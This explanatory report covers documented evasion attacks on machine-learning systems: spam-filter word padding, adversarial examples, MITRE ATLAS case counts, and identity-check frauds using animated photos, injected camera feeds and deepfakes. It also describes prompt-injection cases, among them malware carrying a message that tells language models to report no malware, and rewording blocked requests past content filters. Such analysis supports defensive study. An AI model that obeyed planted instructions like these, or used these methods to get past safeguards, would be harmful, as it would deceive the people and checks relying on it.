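# Real-world evasion attacks on machine learning systems: the documented cases and what they show about deployment risk

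## What an evasion attack is and what counts as a real one

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has learned from examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer wrote. Email providers use such models to filter spam, banks use them to flag suspicious payments, and phone makers use them to recognise a phone's owner by face. In each case, someone would benefit from a wrong answer. An evasion attack is an attempt to get a wrong answer that favours the attacker by altering or choosing the input to a trained model, without changing the model itself.

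In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. In a theft or inversion attack, the attacker aims to copy the model or recover the data behind it. Security staff often use "evasion" more loosely, for any way of getting past a detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) recommends this wider use, under which poisoning can be a means of evasion. Most of the research literature keeps to the narrow sense, as does *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST.

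### A spam filter and the words that defeat it

Research on evasion attacks began with spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates the first work to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers were working on the same problem, misspelling telltale words and padding their messages with innocent ones. In 2005 they started putting the text inside attached images, which text-only filters could not read. Providers responded with text-recognition software and signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which made them look somewhat like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

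A toy filter with five words and invented weights is enough to show the mechanism.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| prize | +2.0 |
| free | +1.5 |
| click | +0.5 |
| attached | −1.0 |
| meeting | −1.2 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, counts every word it has no weight for as zero, and blocks the message if the total exceeds 2.5. "Click for your free prize" scores 0.5 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.0, so the filter blocks it. Adding a line about a meeting lowers the score to 2.8, still too high. Adding "details attached" at the bottom lowers it to 1.8, and the message goes through with the offer unchanged. Writing "pr1ze" instead of "prize" in the original message would also have worked, because the filter has no weight for that string and the score would have dropped from 4.0 to 2.0.

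The naive Bayes filter was for years the most popular kind of spam filter. It gives each word a weight, which is the natural logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. A word with a weight of +2.0 is about seven times as common in spam. The filter treats each word as independent evidence and adds the weights, so enough words typical of legitimate mail will outweigh any word typical of spam.

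In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and the more accurate maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spam was already full of them. Adding the most common English words helped, but a spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were frequent in news reports or newsgroups but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. None of these attacks required contact with the filter.

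A spammer who can send test messages does even better. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one blocked and one accepted message and changes one word at a time until it finds two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and one accepted. It then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that is only just blocked. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. With about 4,300 test messages, the method produced a list from which 20 words were enough to evade the maximum entropy filter, and a longer search of about 69,000 messages cut that to nine. The naive Bayes filter was less accurate but harder to evade, requiring 59 words after the shorter search and 29 after the longer one. Retraining the filters on padded spam was the only remedy that worked, and afterward they blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

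The trick is still in use. *Too salty to handle* (2025), from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes widespread "hidden text salting" in malicious email. Senders add irrelevant text and use style settings to hide it from the reader, but the filter still processes it.

### The textbook definition and why it fits few attackers

Most later research uses a more mathematical definition, which comes from work on image recognition. Let x be an input, y the correct answer for it, f the model and A the attack, so that A(x) is the altered input. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual two conditions:

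||A(x) − x|| ≤ ε  and  f(A(x)) ≠ y

The first condition limits the size of the change to at most ε. The double bars denote a distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel. The second condition requires the model to get the changed input wrong. An input that meets both conditions is called an adversarial example. If ε is small enough, a person may see no difference between A(x) and x.

In 2013, two groups independently found a general method for constructing such inputs. One worked on image networks. The other, Biggio, Corona and colleagues, worked on detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Such a detector computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker wants the lowest score within a maximum distance of the original file. The algorithm computes the gradient, which is the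 direction in which small changes to the input raise the score fastest, and moves the input a step in the opposite direction. If the step exceeds the maximum distance, the algorithm moves the input back to that limit. It repeats this process until the score stops falling. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so a spammer who adds "meeting" before "attached" because it lowers the score more is applying the same method by hand.

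Biggio and colleagues refined their attack in two ways that show they had an actual adversary in mind. They aimed for scores well below the threshold, since a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just passed. They also added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files, because gradient descent alone can reach inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable.

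The trouble is the ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers have to keep their changes small, and ordered attackers by how much freedom they have:

- The change must be indistinguishable to a human.
- The change may be obvious, so long as the content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture or refilm a television screen, and the viewers will put up with it.
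- The input may be anything that does not look suspicious, such as a disguise that guards would take for an ordinary face.
- The input may be anything that carries the payload. Spam has to advertise and malware has to run.
- The input may be anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone alone in a room.

For the first item on that list, they could not find one compelling example among real products. They also examined the scenarios that other papers had used as motivation. The most common was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. They answered that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. The measured distance between two images is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is a large change by the usual measures, but hardly anyone can see it.

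The textbook form gives every researcher the same limit on how much an input can be changed, which makes results comparable. A less visible attack may also go undetected for longer or leave the attacker room for denial. But an attacker who fails with a small change can try a big one, so the formal definition in Apruzzese and colleagues drops the limit. It requires that the altered input keep its true label, and that the model be right about the original and wrong about the new version. Even this definition assumes an original, and a spammer may write the whole message from scratch. An attacker only has to find an input that serves their purpose and that the model lets through, which is a looser problem than the textbook one.

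That matters for defence because a model is usually called robust, meaning that altered inputs seldom change its answer, on the basis of small changes only. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the known defences offer no guarantees against the attacks most likely to occur.

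### Goal, knowledge, capability, strategy

A threat model describes an attacker, and for machine learning it usually has four parts: goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal is what the attacker wants from the model, which may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A spammer needs the filter to label a message "legitimate", while a thief at a face check may need to be identified as one specific account holder. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model. Capability is what the attacker can change, and under what constraints. The sender of a malicious PDF controls the file but must keep the harmful part working, which in practice means adding content and removing none. Strategy is the attack method, which follows from the other three parts and can range from guesswork to gradient descent.

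Knowledge, the remaining part, has three conventional levels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows only the outputs the model returns for given inputs. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the type of model but not its weights. Papers define these labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues compared definitions across papers from the leading security conferences and found that one paper's grey-box attacker had the same knowledge as another's white-box attacker. Biggio and Roli also point out that no attacker is completely ignorant. Someone trying to fool a malware detector knows that it judges programs, has some idea of what it was trained on, and must know roughly which features it uses, or their changes will have no effect.

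One option for an attacker without the model's weights is to send queries, inputs meant only to show how the target responds. If the response includes a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient from small differences between scores. If it is only a yes or no, the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two. Vassilev and colleagues put the number of queries for recent methods at typically under 1,000. Whether an attack is worth that many queries depends on its scale. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test emails reasonable for finding a word list that would get 10 million messages through a spam filter, but 10,000 possibly too many if the filter protected only 1,000 mailboxes.

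The other method is transfer, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, crafts an input that evades it, and sends that input to the real target. This often works because models trained on the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Biggio and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by labelling the substitute's training data with the target's outputs.

### The model is one part of a system

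So far, this section has described attacks on a model alone. Outside the laboratory, an attacker faces a whole system, which also includes preprocessing steps, hand-written rules, other models, usage limits and human reviewers. Rules handle some inputs before they reach any model.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first checks for automation, such as scripts and bots. The second checks whether the account or access token behind a post is legitimate, and the third checks for behaviour unlike that of normal users, such as unusually fast actions. Only the fourth examines content, using the kinds of image and text classifiers studied in research papers. An attacker who sent a thousand rapid queries would run into the first layer. Blocked attackers generally cannot tell which layer stopped them, and the same post may lead to a ban, a puzzle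 to solve or no visible reaction.

Apruzzese and colleagues call this kind of system invisible, because the people it judges may not know whether anything happened, or when, or why. An attacker therefore lacks much of the information a query attack needs. A spammer with a mailbox at the target provider can check whether a test message reached the inbox, but someone whose payment is delayed for two days learns very little, because either a model or a clerk may have held it up.

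A model's weaknesses alone are little guide to how secure the whole system is, because the other parts can add weaknesses or protection. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked their own organisation's systems, the weakness often lay in the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. One model would let an invalid input through to the next, which wasn't built to handle it. Some attacks work even though the model makes no mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues cite one on image recognition in which the preprocessing step turned the attacker's picture into a different one, which the model then labelled correctly. But attackers in the study by Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with access to the weights and code, so a system is much better protected if it stops answering after several bad inputs.

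### Incidents, exercises and laboratory demonstrations

Claims that evasion attacks happen "in the real world" mix several kinds of evidence. Vassilev and colleagues list both actual attacks and research demonstrations under that heading. In one case, people wore masks or used deepfakes to get past the identity checks run by the company ID.me and claim unemployment benefits. In another, researchers beat the email filter of the security firm Proofpoint by training a copy of it. Vassilev and colleagues add that the researchers' demonstrations led to no attacks in the wild. Attacks and demonstrations differ enough to deserve separate names.

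An incident is an attack on a deployed system by someone who meant to gain or do harm. It shows that someone considered the attack worth the effort and, if the attack succeeded, that the whole system failed, not just a model inside it. Incidents are poor evidence of how attackers craft their inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, thought it unlikely that the attackers had used gradients, but they could not rule it out because a finished page doesn't reliably show how it was made. Incidents are also a biased sample, because when an evasion works, the system classifies the input as harmless, and nobody records a case unless something else exposes the attacker. A short list of incidents could therefore mean that there were few attacks or that many went unnoticed.

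The Proofpoint case is an exercise, meaning an attack on a real product by researchers or a hired test team, without malice. An exercise can prove that people with a certain level of skill and access defeated the version of the product they tested. It does not show whether a criminal would have made the same effort when a stolen password or a cruder trick was available.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a model that they built or ran themselves. Lowd and Meek's study is one, even though it used real Hotmail messages, and so is the PDF work of Biggio and colleagues. Such demonstrations provide the best evidence of how attacks work, because the researchers control every condition and can explain why an attack succeeded and how the result changes with the attacker's knowledge. They show that a weakness exists under stated assumptions, but not necessarily that it survives the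 other parts of a working system. Researchers seldom test whether it does. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 20% of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 experimented on real systems.

People who keep public records of attacks have begun to sort them in a similar way. In May 2026, Cunningham (2026) announced a "Technique Maturity" filter for ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's register of attacks on AI systems.

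## How often attacks are reported: incident registers and surveys

There is no official count of evasion attacks. The closest substitutes are public registers of individual cases and surveys in which people who build or protect models report what they have seen.

### Three registers and their entry rules

ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. MITRE started it in 2020 with Microsoft's help, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from the security training company CyberDefenders. Outsiders can propose case studies, and MITRE recently made this easier with new submission workflows. MITRE labels each case "incident" or "exercise", and a case does not need a victim, since exercises include some laboratory demonstrations.

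The AI Incident Database records events in which an AI system allegedly hurt someone or nearly did. Members of the public submit reports of these events, mostly news articles, and editors group the reports into numbered incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find such events in the news. An attack that the press never covered is unlikely to appear in either.

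Registers have different rules, so the same event can count as an attack in one and as research in another. In one case, researchers noticed that ChatGPT recommended software packages that did not exist. They uploaded an empty package under one of the invented names and recorded over 30,000 downloads. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 731, while MITRE classes it as an exercise.

A 2022 keyword search of the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports, returned two hits for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Journalists seldom use either term. For example, the title of the database's entry on ProKYC, a tool for getting past identity checks with faked video, refers to "deepfake-based account fraud". The low counts are therefore better evidence that news reports rarely use the research terms than that the attacks are rare.

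### What ATLAS contains

The cases in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) are easier to count, because MITRE labels each one and breaks it into steps, each assigned to a technique. The July 2026 data file contains 68 case studies.

| Case studies in ATLAS, July 2026 | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| With a step that MITRE classes as evading a model | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| The same, without three doubtful exercises | 5 | 10 | 15 |
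| With a prompt injection step | 2 | 28 | 30 |

One incident appears in both the evasion and the prompt injection rows.

The three doubtful exercises involve something other than evasion. In one, researchers planted a backdoor in the models inside mobile apps, changing the models and not just their input. In another, they found models in unprotected online storage, where an intruder could have tampered with them. In the third, they extracted models from the Google Photos app, and evasion is mentioned only as a possible next step for an attacker.

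Two of the remaining ten exercises, both from the security company Palo Alto Networks, look more like laboratory demonstrations. In one, its researchers attacked a model they had built to resemble their production model, and in the other they attacked a publicly available one. That leaves eight tests on products or services.

The count also misses some cases. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold access to an image generator and reworded blocked requests until they passed the content filters. This is evasion in the ordinary sense, but MITRE files it under "jailbreak", its term for getting a language model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers who stole data through Microsoft's Copilot assistant worded their email to get past a classifier for malicious instructions, which MITRE records as prompt crafting. Other reasonable choices about what to count would change the total by a few cases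 in either direction.

### The five evasion incidents

Only two of the five incidents are documented cases of attackers getting past a whole system and taking money. Both involved face checks, one at the Shanghai tax office and the other at ID.me, which checked unemployment claimants for California.

The other three are weaker evidence of successful attacks:

- Phishing pages with altered logos got past one image model in a commercial detector, but other parts of the detector caught them. This is the case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied.
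- ProKYC is on sale to criminals, and MITRE describes how a buyer could use it. The case study does not name any exchange that the tool deceived.
- A malware prototype called Skynet contained a message telling language models to report that they had found no malware. The security company Check Point tried it on several models, and it did not work.

The incidents also differ from the exercises in method. In seven of the ten exercises, the testers built, copied or stole a model to work out their attack, or ran an automated search for an input that would succeed. None of the five incidents includes such a step. The attackers used wigs, animated photographs, edited logos, deepfake software and a written instruction. Investigators may have missed some preparation, but they didn't need to assume any to explain the attacks.

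The exercises and the incidents also differ in purpose. MITRE assigns each step to a tactic, the attacker's immediate aim. In five of the ten exercises, the tactic for the evasion step is "impact", so the model's wrong answer was itself the damage. In the incidents, evasion was always a means to something else. Three attackers wanted to get into an account or service, and two wanted to avoid detection. A test that ends when the model gives a wrong answer leaves out the rest of the attacker's work, such as collecting the money.

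All ten exercises succeeded, at least against the model under test. This probably reflects what people choose to write up, since a team that fails to fool a product has little to publish. The exercises are therefore no basis for estimating how often a competent attacker would succeed.

The 13 incidents without an evasion step show what else attackers do to AI systems:

| What happened | Incidents |
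|---|---|
| Attackers distributed malicious software or models through public repositories or a product update | 4 |
| Attackers took over computing power or paid access to language models | 2 |
| Attackers fed bad data to a system that learned from it | 2 |
| Malware used a language model service to receive or generate commands | 2 |
| Companies copied a rival's model by querying it on a large scale | 1 |
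| A group sold access to an image generator with its safeguards bypassed | 1 |
| Researchers found a company's private code and data exposed | 1 |

Much of this is conventional computer crime with an AI system as the target or the tool. The last row should not count as an incident, because it involved researchers who meant no harm. They found that anyone could register for access to the private code of Clearview AI, a face recognition company.

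### The shift from classifiers to language models

ATLAS has grown quickly, but evasion accounts for little of the recent growth. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) describes a release with 15 case studies, 11 of which include evasion by current labels. The register reached 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE has since added 35 more, of which four include evasion and 24 include prompt injection.

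This is a change in what researchers test and what MITRE collects, and it does not show that attackers have stopped trying to evade classifiers. Language models that read email and operate other software are newer targets, and a successful demonstration on a well-known assistant gets attention. MITRE's own work has also shifted toward language models. Cunningham reports that the first attack scenarios MITRE scripted for defenders to rehearse included prompt injection against company chatbots.

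There is even less evidence of malicious use for prompt injection than for evasion. Of the 30 case studies that include prompt injection, 28 are exercises. The two incidents are Skynet, which is not known to have worked, and an attempt to make Amazon's coding assistant delete users' files, which failed because of a syntax error in the attacker's code.

### What the maturity labels measure

In September 2025, MITRE also began to label techniques by "maturity", which it defines as the level of evidence behind their use. There are three levels:

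- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team, meaning a team hired to attack a system as a test, or other researchers have shown it on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The scale helps defenders separate threats that attackers have used from those that exist only in papers. But it labels techniques rather than individual cases, and one attempt is enough for the top level, "Realized," even if the attack failed. A technique that one criminal tried once therefore gets the same label as one that thousands use every day.

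One mislabelled case can distort a technique's rating. MITRE gives its top rating, "realized", to the technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as models and training data. Among the 68 case studies, the only incident that uses this technique is Clearview, where MITRE writes only that adversaries "could have downloaded" the training data. Unless MITRE has other evidence, the rating rests on something that no attacker is known to have done. MITRE rates the narrower technique of acquiring public datasets "demonstrated", and all six case studies that include it are exercises.

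MITRE labels 50 of the 68 ATLAS case studies as exercises, and some of those did not target a system in service. CyberDefenders nevertheless describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems". A reader who took that description literally would count 18 real evasion attacks, but the register documents two clear successes.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that never became public, because respondents can speak anonymously. The available surveys are small, and some ask about preparedness instead of attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations and found that 25 lacked the tools they needed to secure their machine-learning systems. This is evidence of weak defences, but it does not show how often the organisations were attacked.

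Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked about attacks more directly in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners. Three of them, about 2%, described an evasion attack. Even if the 139 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. Their answers also covered very different systems. Spammers constantly try to evade spam filters, but a model that forecasts a factory's demand for parts may never be attacked, so an average over both is a poor guide to how often either kind is attacked.

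The figure counts people rather than attacks, so one respondent at an email provider could have seen millions of evasive messages and would still count once. Respondents can describe only the attacks they noticed and recognised as such. Someone who treats a padded spam message as ordinary spam might sincerely answer that their model has never been attacked.

### Why the counts err in both directions

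The public record undercounts attacks, partly because successful evasions tend to go unnoticed. The man who deceived ID.me, for example, filed at least 180 claims over more than a year. Victims also have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting an attack can embarrass them and help the next attacker. The company or project behind the attacked product reported only six of the 18 ATLAS incidents, while security companies reported eight.

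Cases that do become public can take years to reach a register. The ID.me fraud began in October 2020, and MITRE added it in October 2023. The phishing case took nearly three years from the publication of the research, and Skynet took six months. Registers will therefore undercount attacks from the most recent period.

Registers also over-represent novel attacks. None of the 68 case studies is an ordinary spam campaign that got past a filter, although this is probably the most common kind of evasion. MITRE has little reason to add one, because a catalogue of techniques needs only one example of each. A single entry can therefore represent 180 fraudulent claims, a collection of phishing pages or one unfinished piece of malware, so dividing the number of entries by the number of deployed models would not give a meaningful attack rate.

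Other pressures make the record too large. Security companies find many of the cases and also sell protection against them, so they have a commercial reason to present a failed attempt or a tool for sale as a new threat. Their reports can still be accurate, and Check Point did say that Skynet's trick had failed. But once a failed attempt or a tool for sale is in a register, it counts as one incident, the same as a fraud that worked for a year.

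These errors affect different kinds of attack, so they do not cancel out. Low-effort, repetitive evasion is almost certainly far more common than the register counts indicate. The registers contain many successful tests of sophisticated attacks that use optimisation algorithms but no clear malicious case, though some malicious cases could have gone unnoticed.

None of the 68 case studies concerns payment or loan scoring, power grids or medical diagnosis, which are some of the areas where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Five banks and a hospital company contributed to MITRE's latest phase of work on ATLAS, so a lack of contact with finance and health care does not fully explain the absence. Companies in these sectors may have seen no such attacks, or they may have kept them private.

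## Criminal cases: face and document checks deceived for money

Banks, tax offices and benefit agencies let people prove their identity from home with a phone and an identity card. Both clear successes in MITRE's register, in Shanghai and in California, were attacks on such checks. They are better documented than most evasion attacks because prosecutors brought charges and had to explain how the fraud worked.

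### The four stages of a remote identity check

Providers arrange their checks differently, but a full check has four stages:

1. Document reading. The applicant photographs a passport or driver's licence. Software extracts the name, date of birth and photograph, and looks for signs of forgery such as a wrong layout.
2. Face match. The applicant takes a selfie, and a model compares it with the photograph on the document or in an official database.
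3. Liveness check. Software tests whether the face before the camera belongs to a living person who is present. An active check asks the person to nod, blink or turn their head. A passive check looks for traces of a fake in ordinary video.
4. Risk rules. The provider compares the application with earlier ones and with what it knows about the device, phone number and address.

The face match is the stage most similar to the image models in the research literature. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The software computes a similarity score for the two lists and accepts the pair if the score is at or above a threshold the provider chooses. A higher threshold rejects more impostors, but also more honest people whose looks have changed since their passport photograph.

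A high score means only that the two pictures show the same face. If a forger puts their own photograph on a licence in someone else's name, the model is right to report a match, and a more accurate model will report one too.

Attackers can deceive a liveness check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a mask, a photograph or a screen. In a camera injection, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the software prepared video in place of live video. A liveness check designed to spot the edge of a paper mask or the glare of a screen will find neither in injected video.

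### Shanghai: animated photographs and a replaced camera feed

In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over false tax invoices. The pair had been operating since 2018. The South China Morning Post covered the case in English in *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Chinese businesses use official invoices to document what they have paid, so a shell company can sell invoices for purchases that never took place.

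To register such a company, the group had to get the supposed founder through a face check on a government platform. *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, by the Xinhua Daily Telegraph reporter 兰 (2021), gives the most detailed account of how they did it. Members of the group who specialised in face checks bought high-resolution portraits of strangers, with the matching identity details, for 30 yuan (less than $5) each. They used an ordinary photo-animation app to turn a portrait into a video in which the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth. During the check, the camera of a modified phone never started, and the platform received the video instead.

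The specialists also got past the face check in an app that manages electronic business licences. They then added a clerk to the company's licence, and the invoice sellers used the licence in the clerk's name.

The face match in this case was correct, since the portrait showed the person whose details the group had bought. Those details were genuine, so there was no invented identity to detect either. The liveness check failed by accepting a moving photograph as a living person, which was possible only because the platform did not verify that the phone was sending what its camera recorded.

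The Xinhua report gives 500 million yuan as the face value of the false invoices, including price and tax. Zhu, in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, also reports from the prosecutors that the invoices totalled more than 500 million yuan. Several accounts misreport this amount as the proceeds. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says the pair allegedly netted 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, and the case study in MITRE ATLAS says they collected $77 million. Someone who sells a false invoice earns a fee from the buyer, and none of these accounts states the fee. At a hypothetical rate of 2%, the group would have taken in 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. The South China Morning Post gives the gain only as "millions of yuan".

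Zhu reports that two people went to prison and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan, about $10,800. That would be a surprisingly small fine for someone who had kept tens of millions of dollars.

The conviction also helps explain why such cases are hard to find. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a report in the Xinmin Evening News, says the people who beat the face checks were guilty of infringing citizens' personal information, so anyone searching court records for attacks on AI would have to look under a privacy offence. The Hongkou prosecutors had received 50 cases of that offence, involving 104 people, since 2019. They described breaking face recognition as a new variety of it but gave no separate count.

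### ID.me: one face under many names

In the California case, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021, using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. He did not imitate anyone's face. The official account is *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a May 2023 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California.

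To pass ID.me's check, Jaklitsch sent in forged driver's licences that carried the victims' details and his own photograph, along with matching selfies. He wore a wig in both. In an affidavit quoted in the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022), a federal agent said Jaklitsch looked the same "regardless of the ID theft victim's age or sex". The wig may have been meant to hide his identity, since it did not make him resemble the victims.

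Weiss (2022) points out in *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* that the selfie matching worked correctly, because the face on the licence really was the applicant's. The failures were in two other stages. The document check accepted forged licences, some of them crude. One had no city in the address, according to Frank on Fraud, a blog that is careless with the amounts but reproduces details of the complaint. The risk rules did not stop him from applying under dozens of names, even though he reused phone numbers as well as his face.

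Like ID.me, the state and Bank of America missed the pattern. The state approved the claims, and the bank mailed the debit cards. Investigators found that at least 18 cards, in nine names, had gone to his apartment. A rule that counted cards per address could have flagged this without an image model.

ID.me did identify him in the end. The investigation began in December 2020 after the company flagged him, but the claims went on for another year. The known size of the fraud also kept growing:

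| | Indictment, January 2022 | Sentencing, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 78 | at least 180 |
| Amount sought | more than $2.5 million | more than $7.5 million |
| Amount lost | more than $900,000 | at least $3.4 million |

The state paid about 68 of the first 78 claims, or 87%. The court sentenced Jaklitsch to six years and nine months, but the sentence also covers a separate fraud in which he and possibly others obtained $1.2 million in pandemic business loans. The loan applications went through an online form that required little documentation, and prosecutors do not mention a face check.

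The Shanghai fraud took more technical skill than Jaklitsch's. Someone had to alter a phone to replace its own camera feed, and the specialists had to know which movements the platform would require. Jaklitsch needed stolen data, passable forgeries and persistence. His case still has the larger documented loss, since nobody has published what the Shanghai group earned.

### Buying the skill instead of learning it

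The Shanghai specialists also sold their services. They told investigators that they had broken face checks in government, security, finance, payment and shopping apps, charging 25 to 300 yuan a job. The reporter 兰 found online chat groups for this trade, with 100 to 300 members each. A seller in one group offered a modified phone for 1,650 yuan, about $250, and promised that every app on it would skip the camera. Because this was an advertisement to a stranger, it is better evidence of the phone's price than of what the phone could do.

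A case before the Guangzhou Internet Court involved the same trade, but customers needed no equipment. According to BTW Media, a man surnamed Zheng ran services called "Check Head" and "Pass Face". Customers uploaded a photograph, and he turned it into a moving video of the face that could open the person's bank and payment accounts. He also sold portraits that matched particular identity card numbers for about 15 to 20 yuan each. The case is good evidence that people paid for such videos, but it doesn't show how many accounts they opened.

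ProKYC is the best-known product of this kind outside China. Its name refers to "know your customer" rules, which require financial companies to identify their customers. Maor (2024), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, reported that criminals could buy the tool on underground forums and that the seller had tailored it to cryptocurrency exchanges. In the seller's demonstration video, the tool generates a face, places it on a forged Australian passport and creates a clip of the face turning left and right. The clip then replaces the webcam feed, and a few minutes later the exchange Bybit appears to approve the account.

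Unlike in the two court cases, the person here never existed, so there is no victim to notice a strange account. The photograph on the document matches the face in the video because the same software made both.

The evidence for ProKYC is much weaker. Cato Networks, which sells network security, got it from a seller who wanted customers. Maor mentions favourable reviews from criminals but does not identify any account that a buyer opened. Maor also cites an estimate of $5.3 billion lost to new-account fraud in 2023, but the estimate covers every method of opening a false account and does not separate out faked video. The evidence supports little more than an allegation, and the AI Incident Database includes the word "allegedly" in its title for the case.

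An exercise from the same year makes the seller's demonstration more believable. A team at iProov, which sells face checks, took pictures of its targets from public sources and used free software to put a target's face over a live performer's. It then sent the result to a phone in place of the camera feed. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that the team completed a simulated sign-up for a financial app without raising an alarm in the liveness check. The team used an ordinary phone with its built-in protections in place, whereas the Shanghai group had needed a modified one. Because the face swap ran live, the performer could respond to prompts, which a prepared video cannot do.

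The test took place in a test environment, so it does not show that a bank's other controls would have left the account open. iProov also has a commercial interest in the result. Its chief scientific officer speaks of "an explosion in attack vectors" over 12 months, but Mitchell's article includes no count to check this against.

### What banks have reported

Banks have to report suspicions to regulators, who therefore see more cases than any one company. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, told financial institutions in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023. Many of the schemes involved altered or generated images on identity documents. In some, criminals opened accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds, including card fraud, loan fraud and online scams.

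FinCEN's alert is the strongest evidence that such attacks reach ordinary financial institutions, but it does not give the number of accounts or the total loss. The reports describe suspicions, and a bank that finds an odd-looking photograph may be unable to tell whether software generated it or someone edited it by hand. Banks often discovered the fakes only when they reviewed the documents used to open an account, so fakes that passed the first check and were never reviewed again are missing from the data.

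The alert concerns the account holder's identity. Other models screen later payments for signs of fraud, and the section on finance covers those models.

### Clocking in for absent colleagues

Some face checks only record attendance. In October 2025, a resident of Wenzhou, in eastern China, complained that neighbourhood committee staff were clocking in for absent colleagues by printing the colleagues' faces on paper and wearing them as masks. The Star's *China public servants use face masks to bypass facial recognition* (2025) attributes the story to the local newspaper, Wenzhou City Daily. Must Share News' *Community officials in China allegedly use printed masks to falsify attendance records* adds that the complaint included the community's Party secretary. NDTV's *The $2 Hack Used By Chinese Workers To Outsmart Facial Recognition* reports that one person could clock in several others.

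This is a very simple presentation attack. If the account is accurate, the attendance terminal either had no liveness check or had one that a sheet of paper could defeat. But the account remains an accusation. NDTV wrote that the authorities were expected to look into it by 31 December, and none of these reports includes a finding. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks*, presents it as established fact.

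In 2021, a manager at a security company had already told the Xinhua reporter that some employees paid hackers 30 yuan a month to defeat the face check in an attendance app.

The evidence is firmer for a wage fraud on a Hong Kong building site, because the defendants confessed. Workers had to scan their faces at the start and end of each shift, and the main contractor calculated their pay from the records. Eight people admitted charges over false attendance worth about HK$250,000, according to the city's anti-corruption agency, ICAC. The agency later announced a prison term in *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system*.

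One of the accused had authority to operate the attendance system, so the accused may not have had to fool a model. An operator who can register faces or correct records has easier options. Readers can't tell from a headline about "beating facial recognition" whether someone fooled the model or misused access to the system.

### Which part failed in each case

| Case | Evidence | What the check received | Main weak point |
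|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai invoices | Convictions | A real person's photograph, animated | Liveness check and camera feed |
| ID.me | Conviction | The attacker's own face on forged licences | Document check and risk rules |
| ProKYC | Seller's demonstration | An invented face on a forged passport and in a video | Document check and camera feed |
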